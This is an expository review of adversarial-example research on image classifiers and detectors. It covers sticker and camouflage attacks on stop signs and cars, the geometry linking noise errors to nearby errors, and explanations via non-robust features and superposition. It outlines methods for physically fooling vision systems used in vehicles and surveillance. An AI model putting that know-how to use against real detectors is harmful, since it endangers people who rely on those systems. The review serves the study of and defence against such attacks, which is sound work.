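Around the time EOT appeared, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) described black and white stickers for a real stop sign. Its method averages over a fixed set of photographs instead of random transformations. With the stickers on the sign, the target classifier gave the attackers' chosen label in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle.

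Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to the original team's test of the stickers, which cropped every frame to the sign and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. This removes most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a detector has to find the sign and usually places its box a little off.

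Lu and colleagues also found it puzzling, on theoretical grounds, that a network's errors would line up so closely with camera positions. If a pattern fools a network from every distance and angle, the network must misclassify a continuous three-dimensional family of images near it, with one dimension for scale and two for angle. They thought it more likely that the close cropping had hidden the problem.

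Two months later, three of the same four researchers fooled both detectors. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, minimised Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score over frames from 12 videos. This is EOT with real views in place of simulated ones. A tiny change was enough for a single picture, but a pattern that worked across many frames required a large, obvious change.

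They printed three of these patterns, and only the most extreme one worked well on a real sign. When the sign had trees behind it, Faster R-CNN detected the brighter print of this pattern in 1 of 35 frames, compared with 29 of 35 for an ordinary sign, even though the ordinary sign was smaller. When the background was sky, the detector found the altered sign in 22 of 24 frames at close range. At long range against the sky, it missed both the altered and the ordinary sign every time, so those misses are not evidence that the attack worked.

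Lu, Sibai and Fabry suggest that tiny perturbations work by adding up many small numerical effects, which any change of view disrupts, while obvious patterns work because the network recognises them as patterns. This would mostly resolve the puzzle about the sheet, because a network trained on objects from many angles learns to recognise shapes from many angles, and would recognise the attacker's pattern in the same way. It would also fit Luo and colleagues' finding, because their perturbations did not resemble anything the network had learned to recognise. The hypothesis is plausible, but the detection rates alone don't establish it.

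The remaining dispute was mostly about the size of the perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues note that the stickers are far from subtle, and that they count as a small perturbation only when size is measured by counting the changed pixels and ignoring how much they change.

### Later attacks on physical objects

Other teams soon attacked detectors too. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extends the sticker method. Some of its stickers and posters make a detector miss a stop sign, while others, which people would ignore, make it report a stop sign where there is none. *ShapeShifter* (2018) presents stop signs that fool Faster R-CNN, though people would probably notice their patterns. For comparison, it includes a selection of real stop signs from a public dataset that the detector also got wrong, although nobody had optimised them to fool anything. Some of these had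 graffiti or stickers, and others were partly hidden.

Attackers can also affect a camera's view of an object without touching the object. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker with dots that goes over the camera's lens.

Much of the later work uses camouflage that covers a whole vehicle. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) say that EOT is still the usual objective for this, but they object to averaging over views because a texture can do well on average and still fail from certain angles. They found that three leading methods failed under similar conditions. Their own method scores each combination of angle, distance and lighting by how hard it has been to attack, and samples combinations with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the score. A small τ concentrates the search on the hardest views. The objection probably applies less to the original form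 of EOT, because a log probability can fall without limit, while the detector confidence that Lou and colleagues minimise never exceeds 1.

The simulated test of the camouflage used 4,320 pictures of a car, in six kinds of weather and from every side. The measure was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the cars and raises fewer false alarms. The camouflage reduced the score of YOLOv3, the detector it was optimised against, from 0.53 to 0.02. It had a much smaller effect on two newer detectors that it was not optimised against, reducing DINO's score from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67. The physical test used a 1:24 scale toy car, so it remains unclear how well the paint would work on a real car.

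The review *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) covers attacks, including wearable ones, on systems that track people across video frames or combine ordinary and infrared cameras. It argues that researchers should study the whole surveillance system instead of one model and report how long an attack keeps working.

How well EOT works in practice depends on how closely T matches the views that a camera will actually have. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured this with printed patches on seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a binder. They photographed each object from about 305 positions, and the patches succeeded in 45% of the photographs. A common shortcut, which warps the patch as a flat image and pastes it into the scene, predicted 52% overall. For cameras less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees to the side, it predicted 60%, but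 the real patches succeeded in only 0.2% of the photographs. At those angles, the flat version still looked much as it does from the front, whereas a real patch would have looked like a thin sliver.

Steep angles did not always make the patches less effective. In photographs taken from one to three metres away, the real patches succeeded 67% of the time at angles beyond 45 degrees, slightly more often than from the front. Yuan and Zhang therefore report success separately for each range of distance and angle, and for some attacks they also subtract the errors the model makes at the same position without a patch. In their larger tests on reconstructed scenes, patches worked from a wider range of positions when the attacker's transformations followed the scene's geometry.

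## How errors in random noise predict errors close by

InceptionV3 misclassified about 30% of the randomly rotated and dimmed photographs that Athalye and colleagues used as a baseline, even though nobody had attacked them. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors on randomly corrupted images and errors very close to a clean image are two signs of the same weakness. If a classifier gets even a small share of a photograph's noisy copies wrong, we should expect an error very close to the original. The published version, by Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019) under the same title, proposes testing defences by measuring error in noise, which takes little computation.

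### Two measurements of one error set

Both measurements concern the error set E. Corruption robustness is the chance that a randomly corrupted image is not an error:

P(x ∉ E), for x drawn from q,

where q is a distribution of corrupted images, such as photographs with random noise. Adversarial robustness is the chance that an ordinary image has no error within distance ε:

P(d(x, E) > ε), for x drawn from p.

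Here p is the distribution of ordinary images and d(x, E) is the Euclidean distance from x to the nearest error. The first measurement depends on how much of the noise falls inside E, and the second depends on how close E is to clean images. Both assume that the corruption leaves the correct label unchanged. Ford and colleagues use "adversarial example" only for these nearby errors.

Their argument mostly concerns Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every number in the image, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 0.1 typically changes each value by about 0.1, or about 25 on a scale of 0 to 255.

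### The distance to a flat boundary

Take a linear classifier with two labels and an image x₀ that it gets right. Its boundary is flat, so its error set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a plane. Let D be the distance from x₀ to the boundary, and let w be the direction of length 1 that points straight at it. Noise z moves the image towards the boundary by

w · z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ.

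A weighted sum of independent Gaussian amounts is also Gaussian. Its variance is σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which equals σ² because w has length 1. The movement towards the boundary therefore has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The classifier errs when this movement exceeds D, so its error rate in noise is

μ = P(w · z > D) = Φ(−D/σ),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

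D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at distance 0.23.

The number of values in an image does affect how far away the noisy copies are. The squared length of the noise is a sum of n terms that average σ², so its length is about σ√n. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54 away from the original. An error rate of 1% among these copies implies an error about 0.23 away, which is 24 times closer. If an image consisted of only three numbers, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, which is closer than the error.

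*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) had already proved that classifiers with sufficiently flat boundaries tolerate random noise about √n times as large as an adversarial change. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived similar results for linear and nearly flat boundaries, using the distance to the boundary to predict the effect of the noise.

### Spheres with thousands of dimensions

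These numbers look odd because three-dimensional spheres behave differently. A plane that cuts off 1% of a globe's surface passes 98% of the way from the centre to the pole. In 3,072 dimensions, the equivalent cut is only 4% of the way out.

Noisy copies of an image all lie at nearly the same distance from the original, because that distance combines thousands of small independent amounts. About 95% of them are between 5.4 and 5.7 away, so they form a thin, nearly spherical shell centred on the clean image. But the squared length of the noise, about 30.7, is spread over 3,072 perpendicular directions. Each direction gets about 0.01, which is a movement of 0.1. Whichever direction one chooses, 98% of the copies move less than 0.23 along it. A plane that cuts off even 1% of the shell must therefore pass within about 0.23 of the clean image.

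A better classifier gains distance slowly. For a flat boundary and σ = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

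### Tests on image networks

A deep network's boundary isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still works for one. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misread 1% of the noisy copies. They then used a many-step gradient attack to look for the nearest error within a distance of 1. For most images, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack found an error at about the distance the formula predicts.

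They also compared noise training, which Kindermans and Staats later used, with adversarial training, which uses images that an attack has just altered to fool the network. On average, both methods increased the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training raised the tolerable noise level more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. The adversarially trained network, which they tested only on CIFAR-10, deviated most from the formula. Its errors were further away than the formula predicted from its performance in noise.

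Ford and colleagues found an error close to one CIFAR-10 image without following a gradient. With noise of σ = 0.05, the network misclassified about 1.7% of the noisy copies, each roughly 2.8 from the original. The researchers averaged a large number of these misclassified copies, which cancelled most of the noise but kept the movement towards the boundary that the copies had in common. The network still misclassified the average, which was only 0.33 from the clean image. The gradient attack found an error at 0.12, and the formula predicts 0.11.

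The formula fits other images less well. The ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, but an attack that accepted any wrong label found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, the network would call about 38% of the noisy copies an indri. Ford and colleagues don't report the actual rate, so the network might often have mistaken noisy copies for an indri, or the boundary might have bulged sharply towards the original image.

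The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained to withstand small changes is a clear exception. It got 78.2% of the digits right in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues say it appears to have learned to round pixels towards black or white, which cancels small changes but makes the network far from linear.

The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) also compares networks with linear classifiers, because in most random cross-sections the boundary lies far from the image. However, some of the cross-sections it shows have a highly curved boundary. In *Persistent Classification* (2024), Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues object that high dimension alone does not explain the vulnerability of networks. They measured how much noise an image can take before fewer than 70% of its noisy copies keep its label, and found that adversarial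 images tolerate much less than natural ones. That result is compatible with a flat boundary, since noise can easily push an image that has only just crossed a boundary back over it. They also measured the angle at which a path from a natural to an adversarial image meets the boundary, which is more direct evidence of the boundary's shape.

Random noise worked well as a test of defences. Ford and colleagues used it to test several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including image compression and random resizing. None of them improved accuracy on noisy images. A tester can measure this accuracy by drawing samples, whereas finding the exact distance to the nearest error is intractable for large networks.

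### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

A theorem gives part of the argument a firmer basis. It applies to every error set, whatever its shape, and so to every classifier. Let x be a random noisy copy of x₀, and let μ be the chance that it falls in E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality says that, for every ε ≥ 0,

P(d(x, E) ≤ ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

If μ is below one half, setting ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side Φ(0), or one half. At least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within a distance ε of an error, so this ε is the largest possible median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error.

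The name comes from the older problem of finding the shortest fence that encloses a given area. The answer is a circle. The fence's length matters because it determines how much the field grows when a narrow strip is added all round it. For Gaussian noise, the set of a given probability that grows least is a half-space, which has only one flat side to grow from. With σ = 0.1, if the errors fill a half-space that contains 1% of the noisy copies, 50% of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. If the errors instead fill two half-spaces on opposite sides of the image, with 0.5% of the copies in each, the error rate is the same, but about 80% of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

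The theorem doesn't limit how far the clean image can be from its nearest error. A classifier could be right on everything up to 5.7 from x₀ and wrong on everything beyond. In 3,072 dimensions with σ = 0.1, it would misclassify about 1% of the noisy copies, and a typical noisy copy would be only about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean image would be 5.7 from its nearest error, 25 times as far as the formula for a flat boundary predicts. So the agreement between that formula and real networks on clean images is an experimental finding, and it might not hold for a new kind of network.

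Ford and colleagues also measured the distance that the theorem limits. They attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test image on five networks, and the median distances to the errors they found were close to the theorem's upper limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased these distances mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses the same formula to protect classifiers. Its method classifies an image by taking a vote over many noisy copies. With two labels, if a share p of the copies gets the winning label, the winner stays the same for every image within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p). For p = 99% and σ = 0.1 that is 0.23 again, but here it is a guaranteed minimum. The guarantee applies to the vote, which can be right at a point where the underlying classifier is wrong. A half-space is the worst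 case, since moving an image straight towards a flat boundary loses votes fastest. On ImageNet, the method could guarantee a correct answer within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of images. Researchers still use the formula, for example in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026).

### Two spheres and very few errors

So far the Gaussian distribution has come from added noise. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task in which the clean data have a similar geometry. Each input is a list of 500 numbers that lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere it lies on.

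"Adversarial Spheres" reports that a network trained on 50 million random points from two concentric spheres made no errors on 20 million more. The paper describes the error rate as below 1 in 10 million, although a test of that size supports an upper bound of only about 1 in 7 million with 95% confidence. A gradient attack then searched for errors, returning the point to its sphere after every step so that the correct label could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors when the same kind of network was trained in fewer than 100 dimensions.

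Their theorem is the spherical version of the inequality. If a model has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n.

In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 in 10 million means the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.23, and the network's errors were closer than that.

These errors lie on the data manifold, unlike most of the blatant errors that Kindermans and Staats found with their curves. The difference may be due to the number of dimensions in each manifold. The curves have at most 200 in a space of 3,600, whereas the sphere has 499 in a space of 500, so an attacker can move in many directions while staying on the sphere.

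A second, simpler network shows how errors can be rare but still close to typical points. It squares 500 rotated coordinates, multiplies each square by a learned weight, adds up the results, and classifies the point as "outer" if the total exceeds 1. It makes no errors only if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of its weights were outside that range, but its estimated error rate was at most 1 in 100 billion. A typical point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the effects of weights that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can upset this balance by moving the point towards the coordinates whose weights are too high. When trained on an unlimited supply of new points, the same network learned correct weights and made no errors.

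### Whether photographs behave like the spheres

The spheres are an example of concentration of measure, in which any set with a non-negligible share of the probability lies close to almost every point. If photographs were concentrated in this way, every classifier with an ordinary test error would have errors close to most clean photographs, and a defence would have to reduce test error to help.

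Measurements on real images don't support this. Gilmer and colleagues themselves constructed a set that contains 1% of MNIST digits but is 6.59 away from a digit on average, by placing a half-space at the far end of the direction in which the digits vary most. An ordinary network with a test error of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average, so the geometry of the digits did not force its errors to be that close.

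Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for such sets on CIFAR-10. They covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. One set contained 14.2% of the test images, and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel could bring only 29.2% of the images into it. Mądry and colleagues' network had a similar test error, 12.7%, but attacks of that size succeeded on 53.0% of images. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found better sets. They estimate that a classifier with a test error of about 5% could withstand such changes on more than 93% of images.

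None of these sets comes from a trained classifier, and learning one might be infeasible. But they are good evidence that test error on clean photographs does not by itself make nearby errors inevitable. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) explain why the impossibility theorems might not apply to photographs. A classifier that withstands small changes exists if each class occupies a tiny part of the input space and the parts are far enough apart. They call such data "concentrated" too, but they mean that the data lie in a small volume, which is nearly the opposite of what happens on the spheres.

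### From a nearby error to an error rate

Someone who finds an error at a distance of 0.23 may want to know how often it will matter. For a flat boundary, the answer depends enormously on the amount of noise:

| Noise level σ | Share of noisy copies misread |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.05 | about 1 in 600,000 |
| 0.02 | less than 1 in 10³⁰ |

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that the volume of nearby errors must be very small, because otherwise a few samples of random noise would find one. This is right for noise as small as the attack, with a total length of 0.23, which moves a CIFAR-10 image only about 0.004 towards any given boundary. But when the noise is 24 times as long, one sample in a hundred crosses a flat boundary 0.23 away from the image.

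The formula is also much better at predicting distances from error rates than the reverse. In one of Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 examples, with σ = 0.04, the attack found an error at a distance of 0.159. A flat boundary at that distance would cause errors on about 1 noisy copy in 28,000. The network mislabelled 0.21% of the copies as "frog", about sixty times as many. The discrepancy would look modest on a plot of distances, but a tester who used the attack to estimate the failure rate would badly underestimate it.

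Recent theory treats the two quantities separately. According to *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a classifier's avoidable error under attack is comparable to its avoidable ordinary error plus a term for how exposed its boundary is. Reducing that term can lower ordinary accuracy. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, also distinguishes how much of the data lies within reach of an error from whether a particular attack can reach that error.

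Disturbances in a real camera are rarely independent from pixel to pixel, which weakens the argument further. Prescott and colleagues extended the inequality to correlated Gaussian noise, where the largest standard deviation in any direction replaces σ. If a change in lighting makes all 3,072 values rise or fall almost together, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest standard deviation is about 5.54. An error rate of 1% then guarantees only that a typical altered image has an error within a distance of 12.9, so a classifier could fail in bad light without having any errors close by.

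Even a slight change to the noise can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained ImageNet network on images with heavy Gaussian noise, and it got 57% right. It got 10% right on a public version of the same test, in which the noisy images were stored as JPEGs, with compression traces that people could hardly see.

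## Whether adversarial and natural errors share a cause

In ordinary networks that err more often on images with Gaussian noise, a smaller change to a clean image tends to be enough to cause an error. Many researchers have hoped that adversarial errors are also connected to natural ones, such as those a classifier makes with a new camera or in a new country. If the two kinds share a cause, a repair for one should help with the other, and a tester could use a quick attack to find out what will go wrong in use. If the causes differ, a team could make its classifier resist attacks without reducing its natural errors, and might even add to them.

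### The argument for a shared cause

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, describe a prevailing view that attacks work because classifiers rely on misleading correlations in their training data. Spelled out, the argument for a shared cause goes like this:

1. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label in the training data, whether or not a person would use it.
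2. Small changes to the pixels can reverse some of these patterns, which causes adversarial errors.
3. Some of these patterns stop predicting the label on new data, which causes natural errors.
4. Both kinds of error therefore come from relying on the wrong patterns, and training that removes this reliance will reduce both.

There is good evidence for each of the first three steps, but the fourth doesn't follow from them, because the patterns in step 2 may not be the patterns in step 3. Suppose a classifier recognises cows partly by a faint texture in their coats and partly by the grass around them. An attacker who can only change pixels slightly can reverse the texture but can't remove the grass. A photo of a cow on a beach still has the texture but no grass. Training the classifier to stop using the texture might make it rely on the grass even more.

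### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The best-known evidence for step 2 comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

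which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test. Suppose 1,000 pixels are on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey in pictures of cats and 0.01 darker in pictures of dogs, and each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nobody could see the difference in any one pixel, but the average of all 1,000 has a standard deviation of only about 0.003, so it identifies the animal correctly 99.9% of the time. An attacker who darkens each pixel of a cat picture by 0.02 turns strong evidence for a cat into equally strong evidence for a dog. In the notation above, E[y · f(x)] is about 0.95 before the attack and −0.95 after it.

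To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They took each training image, say a dog, and chose another class, say "cat".
3. They changed the pixels slightly, until the classifier answered "cat".
4. They labelled the altered image "cat", although people would still see a dog.
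5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images and labels, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version, they chose the new class at random for each image. In the other, every image of a given class got the same wrong label, so all dogs became "cat". The table shows the new classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs, for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes:

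| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising because what people can see in those images consistently predicts the wrong label. A classifier that learned only from the visible animals would call every dog a cat and score close to 0% on ordinary photographs, while guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new classifier must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

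The same idea could explain why attacks transfer. Classifiers trained on similar photographs will learn similar non-robust features, so an alteration that reverses those features will fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label images. Transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that learned the most from those images.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

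The alterations may have contained faint traces of things people can see. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a linear classifier that could use only ten features known to withstand small changes. Trained on the random-label images, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so visible patterns must account for some of the result. Goh compares this with an overall accuracy of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Trained on the fixed-label images, the linear classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the objection does not undermine the fixed-label result.

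*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that not every adversarial example contains useful features. Nakkiran altered images so that they fooled one network while ten others still classified them correctly. These attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time against the target network, but a newly trained network gave the intended label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment, a classifier trained on these images got 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on images from the standard attack.

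Nakkiran also produced adversarial vulnerability in a task with no subtle patterns to exploit. The images were all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. But a network trained until it memorised the wrong labels gave different outputs for almost all test images when pixels were changed by just 0.01.

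Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and their paper has a footnote to that effect. The two results are compatible. For a tester, they suggest that an error that fools only one network may be an accident of that network's training, whereas an error that transfers to other networks is more likely to involve a pattern in the data.

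A third objection is to calling non-robust features "useful". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made sets of images that contained mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. They trained networks on each set by several methods, including some that use no labels, and measured how well a simple classifier performed using what each network had learned. On small ImageNet pictures, a network trained with labels on the non-robust images reached 64.5% of the accuracy obtained with the original images. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures, reached only 14.1%. With the robust images, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%.

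They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. This is a good reason to doubt that such features capture anything important about cats or dogs. But classifiers trained with labels may still use them, and most deployed image classifiers were trained this way.

Non-robust features work on new photographs from the same source, so they lower the ordinary test error. They would cause natural errors only if something in deployment disturbed them, as a different lens or compression setting might. This may be why the noise-trained network's accuracy collapsed on JPEG copies of noisy images, though nobody traced that drop to particular features.

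### Shortcuts that people can see

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on what the label means. The standard example is an image's background. In the training images of Waterbirds, a dataset made to study shortcuts, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A classifier can do well on such images by relying on the background, and then misclassify a duck in a forest.

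Scenery is usually a robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, because changing each pixel by a few grey levels doesn't turn a lake into a forest. Attacks that make such small changes are therefore a poor way to discover that a classifier relies on lakes, and training against them does little to reduce that reliance.

Moayeri and colleagues argue that such training can increase the reliance. Suppose a model predicts a number from one genuine feature with a weight of 1. An attacker who may change the input by a Euclidean distance of ε can shift the prediction by ε. Now suppose that in the training data a background feature always has the same value as the genuine one. The model can give each a weight of 0.5 and make the same predictions. The attacker can now shift them by only

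ε · √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71ε,

because the attack has to be divided between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that uses the background. On new data, where the background no longer matches, half of that model's prediction rests on something irrelevant.

The result depends on how the attack is limited. If the limit is on the largest change to any feature, the attacker can change both features by ε and shift the prediction by 0.5ε + 0.5ε = ε, so adding the background brings no benefit. But if the background feature's values are twice as large, a weight of 0.5 on that feature alone gives the same predictions, and the attacker can shift them by only 0.5ε. Moayeri and colleagues prove a general version for linear models, then test twenty adversarially trained image networks on five benchmarks, including Waterbirds. These networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary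 ones did, especially if they were trained with a Euclidean limit.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that the effect can reverse. They used artificial data in which a genuine attribute always matched the label and a misleading one usually did. They trained a classifier, used its gradients to alter the training data, and trained a second classifier on the result. When the misleading attribute was only moderately reliable, alterations with a limit on the largest change made the second classifier depend on it less. When the misleading attribute was almost always right, the improvement remained only if the genuine attribute was easy enough to detect. Standard adversarial training gave similar results. They didn't test photographs, so it's hard to say which case a real dataset falls under.

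### Three features in two dimensions

Non-robust features are patterns in the data, but another explanation concerns how a network stores what it has detected. The activity of one layer is a list of numbers, and many researchers think that networks represent each concept, such as fur, as a direction in the space of such lists. They call these concepts features too. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles, but it can store more than 20 features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

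Take a layer with two numbers that has to store three features: fur, wheels and leaves. The network can spread their directions evenly around a circle:

- fur: v₁ = (1, 0)
- wheels: v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- leaves: v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer holds h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. To read off a feature, the network multiplies h by that feature's direction. The product of any two different directions here is −0.5, so the reading for fur is

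v₁ · h = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃.

The last two terms are interference. When a picture contains only fur, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the network replaces negative readings with zero, it recovers all three features perfectly. Superposition can therefore store features with little error when they rarely occur together.

Now suppose the network reports an animal when the reading for fur is above 0.5, and a picture has fur with strength 0.8. If each feature had its own dimension, an attacker would have to lower the fur by 0.3. With superposition, the attacker can lower the fur by 0.15 and raise the wheels and leaves by 0.15 each. The reading is then 0.65 − 0.075 − 0.075 = 0.5, so changing each feature by slightly more than 0.15, about half as much as before, makes the network miss the animal. In a real layer, hundreds of features may overlap slightly with the target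 feature, and their small effects add up much as the effects of pixels do in a linear classifier.

The same arithmetic can produce an error without an attacker. In a picture of a dog in a car, where fur and wheels each have strength 0.8, the reading for fur is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the network misses the dog.

### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in both directions, using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and try to reconstruct them. They increased superposition by making each feature appear less often, which makes clashes between features rarer and leads the network to store more of them. As superposition increased, attacks could do more damage, except for a dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial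 training reduced superposition. In one comparison, features in the adversarially trained network interfered with each other about half as much as in the ordinary one.

Gorton and Lewis could do only half of this for a real network, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition directly. They compared versions of ResNet18 trained against attacks of different sizes, and estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The activity of the more resistant versions was easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and say they can't think of another explanation. But a layer whose activity varies in fewer directions would presumably also be easier to rebuild, even if its features overlapped just as much.

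They also counted active features. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average and images from a many-step attack activated 351, as one would expect if the attack worked through many interfering features. But images from a one-step attack, which also fools most undefended networks, activated only 128, so activating many extra features in that stage doesn't seem to be necessary for an attack.

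In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) varied the number of dimensions in the layer just before the answer. Their toy task was to identify which of several groups of numbers had the largest sum, so they could recompute the correct answer after every attack. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the attacks pointed almost exactly in the direction the interference formula predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.92. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

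Stevinson and colleagues also changed which inputs tended to occur together. When inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. This second explanation of transfer is compatible with the one from Ilyas and colleagues, since both attribute transfer to regularities in the data.

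The pattern was weaker on photographs. Stevinson and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and checked whether interference between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the scores of other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the last layer had 2 dimensions, but 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded on the networks with the wider last layer, so something other than interference in that layer must have made them possible. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but have not shown that it is necessary.

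*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two explanations. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, but made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones representing non-robust features. At every setting tried, adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70, even at two settings where ordinary training kept all 100. The network then had fewer features to store, which reduced superposition.

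The mechanism is neat, but the experiment's design made the result likely. The attack's size was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1, whereas a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. The attack could overwhelm any weak feature, so keeping those features was of little use. The network also reconstructed its inputs instead of classifying them, so the weak features weren't evidence for any label.

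None of these three papers measured errors on naturally shifted data, so the explanation for the dog in the car remains a hypothesis. One could test it by checking whether a classifier makes ordinary errors more often on unusual combinations of objects than on unusual single objects.

### Does training against attacks help with natural shifts?

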